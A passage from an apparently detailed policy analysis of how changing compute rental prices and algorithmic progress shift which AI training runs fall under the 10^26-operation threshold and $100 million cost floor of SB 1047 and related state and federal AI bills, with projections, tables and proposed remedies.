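Epoch AI's rate is uncertain even for chip purchases. Its 90 percent interval, converted to nominal terms, implies that a 16-bit run will fall below $100 million in 1.7 to 2.9 years. The rate has varied more than that in single years. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, while chips bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more than those bought in 2024. The half-rate scenario is therefore close to what happened in 2024.

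The cost could also fall below $100 million suddenly if hardware improves in bursts. The GB300 offers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 at 2025 purchase prices. If the next generation brought a similar improvement and cloud companies passed all of it on to renters, the cost of the 16-bit run would fall from $222 million to about $95 million.

The cost of the 8-bit run has to fall by only 10 percent to reach the $100 million floor. A drop in rents like the one SemiAnalysis reported for B300 and GB300 contracts in November would bring it to $100.1 million, so it is quite plausible that the cost will fall below the floor in early 2027. It could rise back above the floor within months.

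The cost of the 16-bit run would have to fall 55 percent to reach $100 million. If rents returned to their November 2025 level, undoing the 2026 increase, the run would still cost $142 million. For the cost to fall that far, renters would also have to benefit from better chips.

When the run falls below $100 million depends heavily on whether the 2026 rise in rents was a temporary shortage or a lasting increase. If prices had followed Epoch AI's rate from November 2025, the 16-bit run would have cost about $98 million a year later. The scenarios in the table all start from the higher 2026 prices and never return to that earlier path. If the shortage ended and prices did return to it by November 2027, the run would cost about $67 million then, more than a year before the early 2029 date in the table.

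### Published projections

Several people estimated the cost of 10^26 operations in 2024, and some of their estimates were already below $100 million while others were still above it. The last column of this table shows the crossing date calculated from each estimate with the crossing-date formula. The calculation assumes that computing per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, a figure in common use at the time, and ignores inflation.

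| Estimate | Cost of 10^26 operations | Implied crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, newer chips | $69 million | Already past |
| Heim and Koessler | $70 million | Already past |
| Clark, with an allowance for failures | $104 million | Spring 2024 |
| Clark, A100 | $119 million | Autumn 2024 |
| Scharre | $155 million | Mid-2025 |

Heim and Koessler put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at $70 million, which would have been below SB 1047's $100 million floor in 2024. At that price, $100 million bought 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the bill would have exempted runs between 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations from the beginning.

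In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, published in March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reached almost the same number. His $69.4 million matches a rent of $2 an hour for an H100 that sustains 800 trillion operations a second, or about 40 percent of its 8-bit peak. For the older A100, which can't train in 8-bit, he assumed a rent of $0.80 an hour and 60 percent efficiency, which is high for a large run. At 40 percent, his A100 figure would be $178 million instead of $119 million, which implies that the run would fall below $100 million more than a year later.

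Clark also multiplied his main estimate by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster problems, which raised it from well below the $100 million floor to $104 million. The allowance is sensible for a company's budget, but it isn't clear how much of it would count under a law. New York's 2025 act seemed to leave out failed attempts, but time lost to faults during the final run might still have counted.

At the time, Clark thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single large run, so the floor excluded nearly everyone, whichever of his estimates was right.

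The most detailed projection comes from Scharre (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, he expected a 10^26 run to cost about $155 million in early 2024 and $30 million in 2029, in 2022 dollars. He was studying a compute threshold with no dollar floor and wanted to know how many companies could afford a run that size.

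Scharre started from GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 operations and cost $50 million. At the same price per operation, 10^26 operations would have cost about $238 million in 2022. Scharre's trend for the largest models reached 10^26 operations about 16 months later, and by then better chips would have cut the cost to roughly $155 million.

His published range for that figure, $135 million to $170 million, is too narrow for estimating when the cost falls below $100 million. It roughly matches the range produced by varying only the speed of chip progress. But Epoch AI's range for GPT-4's cost was $30 million to $90 million, which implies $93 million to $279 million for the 10^26 run. The run was therefore already below $100 million in early 2024 at the low end of that range, and would fall below it in early 2027 at the high end.

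Scharre points out that cost projections are much more sensitive to the growth rate than to the starting cost, because errors in the rate compound. This is true over a decade or more, but the starting cost matters more when the crossing is only a year or two away. Scharre's range for chip progress, a doubling every 1.6 to 2.91 years, moves the crossing only from early to late 2025.

Inflation delays the projected crossing slightly. American consumer prices rose by roughly 11 percent between 2022 and late 2025, so by then a fixed $100 million floor was worth about $90 million in 2022 dollars. That moves Scharre's implied crossing from mid-2025 to that autumn.

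He also considered a scenario in which chip progress slows from 2027 and stops by 2035 because transistors can't shrink much further. The total improvement is about the same as if progress continued normally until 2031 and then stopped. That leaves about two more doublings after late 2026, enough to cut the cost of a $222 million run to about $56 million in constant dollars if renters received all the benefit. Physical limits on chips would therefore probably delay the fall below $100 million but not prevent it.

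Forecasts of billion-dollar training runs measure something else, the cost of the largest run of the day. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, and one of Scharre's projections reaches $3.6 billion that year. Those costs rise because developers use more operations each year. The cost of exactly 10^26 operations can fall at the same time. (The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls faster still, because better algorithms need fewer operations.)

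### How the projections compare with actual rents

SemiAnalysis's H100 prices can be used to check the 2024 estimates. This table gives the cost of a 10^26 run at 40 percent utilisation, using the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts and the firm's composite index.

| Period | One-year contract, 8-bit | One-year contract, 16-bit | Composite, 8-bit | Composite, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
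| Second half of 2023 | $104 million | $209 million | $232 million | $465 million |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $82 million | $165 million | $167 million | $335 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $70 million | $140 million | $137 million | $275 million |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $68 million | $137 million | $117 million | $235 million |
| October 2025 | $60 million | $119 million | $99.7 million | $199 million |
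| March 2026 | $82 million | $165 million | $98 million | $197 million |

At one-year contract prices, the cost of the 8-bit run fell below $100 million around the start of 2024. On the composite index, it fell below that level in October 2025. The cost of the 16-bit run didn't fall below $100 million on either measure.

Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million and Clark's of $69 million were therefore a little early. An 8-bit run on a typical one-year contract cost about $82 million when Clark's estimate was new, and fell to $70 million by the end of the year. thezvi's forecast of a cost below $100 million by the end of 2024 was right for that kind of run, but wrong for 16-bit training and for 8-bit training priced on the composite index.

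Scharre's estimate of $155 million for early 2024 was close to the 16-bit contract figure of $165 million that spring. In current dollars, his trend falls to about $96 million in November 2025, when Silicon Data's B200 prices gave $71 million for an 8-bit run and $142 million for a 16-bit run. A year later, his trend falls to about $72 million, but the actual costs had risen to $111 million and $222 million. If prices fall at Epoch AI's rate from here, an 8-bit run would cost about $50 million in early 2029, well above Scharre's estimate of $30 million even after allowing for inflation.

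Until late 2025, it was reasonable to assume that compute prices would fall steadily. Between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, the amount of computing a dollar could rent grew by about 32 percent a year on one-year contracts and 53 percent a year on the composite index. Epoch AI's figure for purchased chips, 45 percent a year, is between the two.

thezvi's other forecast, made in August 2024, was that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. With a month to go, the forecast holds for an 8-bit run on B200s at the two-year contract price, $92 million, but not at Silicon Data's November price.

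## Which models leave coverage and which stay

Falling prices exempt developers whose training runs stay about the same size. They do little to exempt the companies with the largest runs, because those runs grow much faster than C, the compute equivalent of the floor. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. With a fixed floor, C would grow by a factor of only 1.45 a year at Epoch AI's nominal rate for chips.

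The next table starts on the crossing date, when a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. The largest run that year is assumed to use 5 × 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. That was the largest run Epoch AI knew of in September 2026. The last column is for a smaller developer that trains with 2 × 10^26 operations every year.

| Years after crossing date | C | Largest run | Cost of largest run | Cost of a 2 × 10^26 run |
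|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | $500 million | $200 million |
| 1 | 1.45 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | $1.7 billion | $138 million |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^28 | $5.9 billion | $95 million |
| 3 | 3 × 10^26 | 6.25 × 10^28 | $20.5 billion | $66 million |

The cost of the largest run rises from 5 to 205 times the floor in three years. It grows about 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 times that Epoch AI reports for training costs. Even at the 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024, the largest run would cost almost $7 billion by year 3.

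The smaller developer becomes exempt after 1.9 years, or after 1.7 years if the floor rises with inflation and C grows by 49 percent a year. More generally, a run of M × 10^26 operations becomes exempt ln(M) / ln(1 + g) years after the crossing date, where g is the yearly growth rate of C. A developer that repeated Grok 4's training run would become exempt after about 4.3 years.

At Silicon Data's November 2026 price for a B200, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations costs $222 million in 8-bit and $444 million in 16-bit. If prices then fell at Epoch AI's rate, the 8-bit run would become exempt in early 2029 and the 16-bit run in late 2030.

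### Budgets matter more than size

A developer leaves coverage only if its runs get cheaper in dollars. A company that spends $150 million on every run stays above a fixed floor permanently, because it buys proportionally more operations as prices fall. If a company instead increases the operations in each run by 30 percent a year, the cost of each run still falls by about 10 percent a year. A company doing this whose run cost $200 million on the crossing date would become exempt after a little over six years.

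The leading companies' budgets are growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, which is more than $100 million a day. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Much of that money pays for experiments and serving customers, so these totals don't show what any single training run cost. But a company with that budget has little reason to keep the training cost of its main model under $100 million.

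The two-part test applies to each model separately, so a leading company could have a covered flagship model and also train a smaller, exempt model for $80 million.

A flagship model can also fall outside the law because it used too little compute, regardless of its cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used 6.6 × 10^25 operations, though it calls the estimate speculative. If that is right, GPT-5 was below the compute threshold. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the stage after the main training run, and applied it to a smaller model than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI expected compute to rise again with GPT-6.

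### How many models exceed 10^26 operations

The most detailed projection is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year from the money invested in its hardware, the hardware's price-performance and the length of the run. It then estimates how compute is distributed across the other models, using the number of notable models released each year, the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical distribution of compute between large and small runs. Finally, it samples models from the estimated distribution and counts how many exceed a given threshold.

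The three scenarios differ in investment, the total number of models and the number near the frontier:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
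| Total above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Most of the growth in the number of models above a fixed threshold comes from developers behind the frontier. In the median scenario, 235 models have passed 10^26 by 2030, but only 11 of that year's models are near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which uses a similar method, projects 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. It also finds that the number within a factor of ten of the largest model stays at about 15 a year.

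Far fewer models have exceeded 10^26 operations so far than the median projection of 10 by the start of 2026. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 operations but only two above 10^26, Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI thought anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 was plausible for Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 brings the total to three.

Secrecy explains part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's August 2026 table has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some or all of them may have passed 10^26. The true count is probably well above three. Developers also found ways to improve models without larger training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they spent heavily on experiments to find better training methods. It notes that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier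 model but wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

In tests on past data, Epoch AI's method was off by an average of 5 models over two years and 8.5 over five years. Those tests used several thresholds and counted only the new models in a single year, so they don't give an error margin for the total of 235. The projection depends most on the total number of models and how compute is distributed among them. Hardware price-performance hardly affects the projection, but it largely determines which of those models a dollar floor exempts.

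### How many of them a floor would exempt

The median scenario gives a rough illustration, not a forecast, of how many models would be exempt. By 2030, 235 models are above 10^26 operations and just over 100 of those are above 10^27, which leaves at most 135 in between. About 30 of these date from before 2027, so developers would train about 105 models in this range from 2027 to 2029, or 35 a year.

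The calculation tests each model at the prices of its own year, as SB 1047 and New York's 2025 act would have done. It starts from Silicon Data's November 2026 price for a B200 and assumes 40 percent utilisation, a fixed floor, and prices that fall at Epoch AI's nominal rate. It also assumes models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, so about 30 percent use less than 2 × 10^26.

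| Year | C at mid-year, 8-bit | Exempt models, 8-bit | C at mid-year, 16-bit | Exempt models, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 0 |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 8 | 8.2 × 10^25 | 0 |
| 2029 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 |

If every developer trained in 8-bit, the floor would exempt about 23 of the 205 models that pass 10^26 in those three years. If they all trained in 16-bit, it would exempt about 3. If rents stayed at their November 2026 level, it would exempt none.

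Applying January 2030 prices to all 135 models would exempt about 62 of them at 8-bit precision. That is far too many, because the exemptions would include models that cost more than $100 million when their developers trained them.

The estimate could be far too low or far too high. Epoch AI counts only notable models, and it warns that the total could be four or more times higher for models that use a hundredth or a thousandth of the largest run's compute. Its median scenario has the first 10^28 run in 2028, so many models in the exempt range would be that far below the largest run by 2029. But if far fewer models exceed 10^26 than projected, fewer will be exempt too.

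### Matching an older model for less

Capability-equivalent cost, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability, falls faster than the price per operation, because better algorithms and data also save operations. If the operations needed fall by a factor of *a* each year, a model that costs K today can be matched after t years for:

K / ((1 + g)^t × a^t)

At 45 percent annual growth in computing per dollar and *a* = 3, the cost of training an equivalent model falls by a factor of about 4.4 a year. After two years, training the equivalent of a $500 million model costs about $26 million.

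*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this progress. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money. This includes the developers with the largest budgets, so they stay ahead as small developers reach the leaders' earlier level.

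Both effects apply to a dollar floor. With *a* = 3, the best model that an exempt developer can train improves after the crossing date as if its compute were growing by a factor of 4.4 a year, compared with a factor of 15 for the leaders' models. An exempt model can therefore overtake an older covered model while falling further behind the newest ones.

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from large investors and to spread to others later. These investors' lead can shrink if performance reaches a ceiling, because extra compute then adds little. It can also disappear at once if a leading company releases its model's weights for anyone to download.

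DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Grok 4 had scored 147.1 nine months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. At November 2026 prices, an 8-bit training run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's size would cost about $11 million, and one of Grok 4's size about $555 million.

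DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also below a tenth of the 10^26-operation threshold, so it would be exempt even under a law with no dollar floor. Algorithmic progress weakens the compute threshold by itself. A fixed dollar floor weakens coverage further because, as compute prices fall, developers can use more operations and remain exempt.

### A projection of $1 million by 2028

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a federal system of approving AI models before release, uses cost projections from Scharre's report. A model with the capabilities implied by 10^26 operations was projected to cost over $150 million in 2024, $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. These figures imply that the cost falls by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

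The $1 million figure for 2028 is the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, which is why it is so far below Scharre's $30 million for a run of exactly 10^26 operations in 2029.

*Certified Safe* seems to conflate the cost of matching an old model with the cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold. It notes that a single AI chip costs about $30,000 and concludes that unless the threshold rises, the regulator would end up overseeing anyone with a few chips. But a developer that matches an old model for $1 million mostly does so with far fewer operations, so it would be well below a fixed threshold of 10^26. Eight H100s would take about 1,000 years to perform 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision. The regulator would end up overseeing people with a few chips only if it kept lowering the threshold to follow a fixed level of ability.

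### How fast algorithms improve

Published estimates of *a* vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) took the fall in the price of using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts it at about 60 for developers matching a level someone else has already reached.

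Part of the problem is that researchers need models with similar abilities, different release dates and known training compute, and there are few of these. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this approach and got factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but called the method "quite unreliable".

The estimated yearly factor depends heavily on the starting model. It is about 145 going from Grok 4 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but about 15 starting from GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and scored 150.0 with about an eighth of the compute. Most of the gap between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore probably reflects how inefficient Grok 4 was for its time, not nine months of progress. MIRI's estimate may have a similar weakness if inefficient models set its starting points.

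Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and from a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. In the paper's experiments, as Ho describes them, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer whose runs stay small would therefore benefit less than the headline rates suggest. Runs in the exempt range are far larger than those in the experiments, so nobody has directly measured how much their developers gain.

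Ho thinks better data, including data that other models generate, explains much of the rest. That would help followers most, because they can learn from the output of models that leaders have already paid to train.

### How much the floor adds

Suppose a leading company trains a model in November 2026 with 5 × 10^26 operations and the best methods available at the time. The next table shows how long before a competitor could match that model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and how long before it could do so for $100 million. The table assumes the same starting prices and 45 percent growth as before. A competitor is exempt as soon as its model fails either test.

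| Yearly reduction in operations needed | Needs only 10^26 operations | Costs $100 million, 8-bit | Costs $100 million, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 28 months | 19 months | 27 months |
| 3 times | 18 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 10 times | 8 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 50 times | 5 months | 5 months | 7 months |

If the competitor trains in 8-bit, the dollar floor brings its exemption forward by nine months when algorithms improve slowly, but by less than a month when they improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess. If it trains in 16-bit, the floor rarely matters, because the competitor usually drops below 10^26 operations before its cost drops below the floor.

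The floor has more effect later, when C is well above 10^26. Five years after the crossing date, it would let an exempt developer use 6.4 times as many operations as the compute threshold alone would allow. That equals the gain from about 20 months of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year, or about 10 months if it grows tenfold each year.

Capabilities can spread quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities in October 2026. This suggests that the shorter times in the table are plausible, although it doesn't measure what exempt developers can do, because some open-weight developers have large budgets.

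### The floor for fine-tuned models

SB 1047's separate test for fine-tuned models required at least 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million. At Silicon Data's November 2026 price, that many operations would cost about $33 million at 8-bit precision and $67 million at 16-bit. In August 2024, thezvi presumed that the cost would be below $10 million by January 2027. That figure now looks too low by a factor of at least three, or slightly less at the two-year contract price.

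If prices fell at Epoch AI's rate, fine-tuning runs of this size would start to fall below the $10 million floor, and so become exempt, in early 2030 if they used 8-bit precision and in late 2031 if they used 16-bit. Reinforcement learning runs, if they counted as fine-tuning, would take longer to become exempt. At 10 percent utilisation instead of 40 percent, the 8-bit run would cost $133 million, and its cost wouldn't fall to $10 million until late 2033.

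Falling below this floor had a different result from falling below the main one because, as thezvi explains, the original developer remained responsible for any fine-tuned version that didn't meet both conditions. Cheaper computing would therefore have shifted responsibility from the company that did the fine-tuning to the original developer. If 3 × 10^25 operations cost $6 million, another company could fine-tune a covered model with 4.5 × 10^25 operations for $9 million, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result.

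That responsibility could be significant. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

The fine-tuning test also depended on the main one, because it applied only to versions of a covered model. Once a new base model cost less than $100 million to train, a company could spend more than $10 million fine-tuning it without triggering the test.

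### The floor for distilled models

New York's 2025 act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This test had no minimum number of operations, so changes in computing prices would have affected coverage from the first day. A fall in prices would have raised the amount of computing needed to exceed $5 million, and a rise would have lowered it.

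At Silicon Data's prices, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 8-bit operations in November 2025 but 4.5 × 10^24 a year later. A distilled model that used 6 × 10^24 operations would have cost $4.3 million at the earlier price and $6.7 million at the later one. The rise in rental prices would therefore have extended the law to smaller distilled models.

If prices then fell at Epoch AI's rate for five years, $5 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^25 operations, three times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

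Distillation can cost less than the floor even if compute prices don't fall. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. At that ratio, a distilled version of a $150 million frontier model would cost $4.5 million and be exempt. The law would cover the distilled version only if the original cost more than $167 million. DistilBERT was a small model by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for a frontier model.

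The original model also has to generate the text or other output that the smaller model learns from. If the cost of generating that output didn't count as part of the final training run, a developer could have spent well over $5 million on the whole project and remained exempt.

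## Arguments about the drift and ways to correct it

SB 1047's supporters promised that the bill would cover models powerful enough to cause disasters and would leave startups alone. A law can do both while only rich companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. Once computing is cheap enough, a startup can train a model as large as the ones that worried the bill's supporters in 2024. Lawmakers must then choose between covering that model, by using a compute threshold alone, and exempting it, by adding a cost floor.

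### The case for a rising threshold

When Senator Wiener announced the floor, he said "we're not looking to cover folks who are creating smaller models", Transformer reported. According to a page on his California State Senate site, the bill's duties applied only to "the handful of extremely large AI developers". That page and a campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, stated that training a model with more than 10^26 operations would cost over $100 million.

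The $100 million figure began as a claim about what it costs to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the floor made it a legal condition. The floor would change nothing while the claim stayed true, but if prices fell enough to make it false, the law would exempt some models above 10^26 operations because they cost too little to train. None of these statements is a defense of a rising compute threshold as such, but keeping the promise to startups requires one when prices fall.

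The economic argument is that complying with a law costs roughly the same however much a model cost to train. If audits and paperwork cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, they would equal 1 percent of the cost of a $200 million training run and 10 percent of the cost of a $20 million one. The largest developers stay covered anyway, because their budgets grow much faster than prices fall.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, made a similar argument about a fixed compute threshold in October 2026. Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that treated any model above 10^25 operations as a frontier model. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon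 Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that leading models use about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold, and that well-funded companies can more easily afford to comply than small ones.

The draft's wording partly supports him. According to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, the draft defines a "frontier developer" as anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25 operations. That definition has no revenue test, though the draft contains a $500 million one elsewhere, presumably to select larger developers for heavier duties. At Silicon Data's November 2026 price for a B200, an 8-bit run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million. If prices fell at Epoch AI's nominal rate, the same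 run would cost less than $2 million five years later, so "eventually" is fair.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is harder to defend, because few startups train large models from scratch. But many adapt other companies' models, and the draft counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the compute threshold. A startup could push it over by adding slightly more than 3 × 10^23 operations, which would cost about $330,000 in 8-bit. It isn't clear whether the startup would then have "trained" a frontier model. If so, the draft could cover small companies now, even if prices don't fall.

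Anthropic had earlier proposed a test that would have excluded such a startup. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering developers that train models above 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated that framework into legislative language, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026). But the draft dropped the revenue and spending test for the broader group of developers. Another federal draft from 2026, the Great American AI Act, does have a revenue threshold for "frontier developers", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

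### The case against a rising threshold

Heim and Koessler regard raising a threshold to spare small developers as accepting more risk, because a low training cost doesn't make a model safer.

Heim and Koessler apply the same reasoning to the EU's AI Act, which presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. The European Commission can amend that threshold in light of developments such as "increased hardware efficiency". They suspect that this provision reflects a misunderstanding, since cheaper hardware changes who can afford a model of a given size, not what the model can do.

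Better algorithms make it harder to choose a threshold. If developers need fewer operations to reach a dangerous level of ability, regulators have a reason to lower the compute threshold. But the same progress lets more startups and academics reach that level, and a lower threshold would burden even more of them. A dollar floor always favours small developers in this conflict, because falling compute prices raise the number of operations needed to reach it.

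The best counterargument is that society adapts. By the time a small company can afford 2 × 10^26 operations, large companies may have run models of that size for years, and others will have had time to find the dangers and build defences. Heim and Koessler accept that better defences, or evidence that a class of models is harmless, could justify a higher threshold. They treat algorithmic progress only as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to come down. But chip prices aren't directly connected to how quickly hospitals or software companies improve their defences, so a glut of chips could double the effective threshold in a year when nobody had become safer.

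Federal preemption would make a gap in coverage more serious. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic's draft would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, and that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the preemption wording. If a federal law combined broad preemption with a fixed dollar floor, a model that fell below the floor could be covered by neither federal nor state law.

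SB 1047's opponents also objected to the drift, but for a different reason. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) complained that a company above the threshold would be regulated "in perpetuity", while a competitor could train a model six months later, at lower prices, and face different treatment. The complaint is correct, but it applies to a narrow range of training runs. At 45 percent annual growth in computing per dollar, costs fall by about 17 percent in six months, so a six-month delay exempts only runs that would have cost between $100 million and $120 million. In 2026, a delay could have had the opposite effect. Silicon Data's B200 spot price rose 28 percent between May and November, so a run priced at $85 million in May would have cost $109 million in November, and only the later developer would have had duties.

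In *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, from the venture capital firm a16z, the interviewer asked whether attaching a dollar amount to the bill made the compute threshold obsolete. After the crossing date it does, until prices rise again. The interviewer also suggested that the bill's parameters would have covered an Apple Macintosh G4, a home computer from the 1990s, but this confuses operations per second with total operations. A G4 performed at most a few billion operations a second and would have needed hundreds of millions of years to reach 10^26. Still, technical figures in statutes do become outdated quickly, so people look for ways to correct them.

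### One example for every remedy

Suppose a law has a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a $100 million floor, and a run of exactly 10^26 operations costs $100 million in year 0. The cost falls to $80 million in year 1, then rises to $125 million in year 2. That 56 percent rise is about the same as Silicon Data recorded for the B200 and the H100 over the year to November 2026.

One developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in each of three years and pays $120 million, then $96 million, then $150 million. A second developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations each year and pays $90 million, $72 million and $112.5 million. The table shows how many operations a training run must exceed before each version of the law covers it.

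| Version of the law | Year 0 | Year 1, after prices fall | Year 2, after prices rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part test, uncorrected | 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| No floor | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| "Or" instead of "and" | 10^26 | 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Costs at year 0 reference prices | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Floor indexed to current compute prices | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Floor indexed to last year's compute prices | 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
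| Regulator adjusts both figures at once to hold 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Review every two years | 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test, for a company that passes it | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |

Under the uncorrected test, the first developer is covered in year 0, exempt in year 1 and covered again in year 2, although it trains a model of the same size each year. The second developer is never covered.

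**No floor.** Without a dollar floor, the law covers the first developer every year and never covers the second. But it also continues to cover runs of 10^26 operations no matter how little they cost. After five years of decline at Epoch AI's nominal rate, a run that once cost $100 million would cost about $16 million and bring the same duties.

If the law joined the compute and cost thresholds with "or" instead of "and", a fall in prices would change nothing, because the compute threshold would still cover the first developer. The rise in year 2 would bring in the second developer, whose run would then cost more than $100 million. This effect could have been large in 2026. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 operations. In 16-bit on B200s, a run of that size would have cost $94 million at Silicon Data's November 2025 price and $147 million a year later, so an "or" rule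 would have covered it only at the later price.

The statute could set a fixed reference price, for example by counting every 10^18 operations as $1, whatever they cost on the market. The first developer's run would then count as $120 million in any year. This works only if the reference price is per operation. If the statute fixed a price per chip-hour instead, developers who moved to faster chips would need fewer hours for the same run, and their official costs would still fall.

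A floor indexed to compute prices falls to $80 million in year 1, so it covers the first developer's $96 million run. In year 2 the floor rises to $125 million, and the developer's $150 million run is still above it.

An index takes time to publish. If the law used the previous year's price, the floor would still be $100 million in year 1, and the first developer would be exempt. The floor would drop to $80 million in year 2, just as prices rose, but the law still wouldn't cover anything below the compute threshold of 10^26. If prices fell steadily at Epoch AI's rate, a one-year lag would leave an exempt range up to 1.45 × 10^26, which would stay the same size instead of growing every year.

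A regulator who can change both the compute threshold and the dollar floor could restore the original scope in year 1 by lowering the floor to $80 million. SB 1047's agency couldn't have done this, since it controlled only the compute threshold. The regulator could also cover the second developer in year 1 by lowering the compute threshold below 9 × 10^25 and the floor below $72 million. Lowering only one would have no effect on that developer. When prices rise, the regulator needn't do anything to keep the line at 10^26.

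Legislators don't always want to let officials adjust a law's definitions. California's SB 53 originally let the Attorney General adjust its definition of a developer by regulation. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes made to address opposition.

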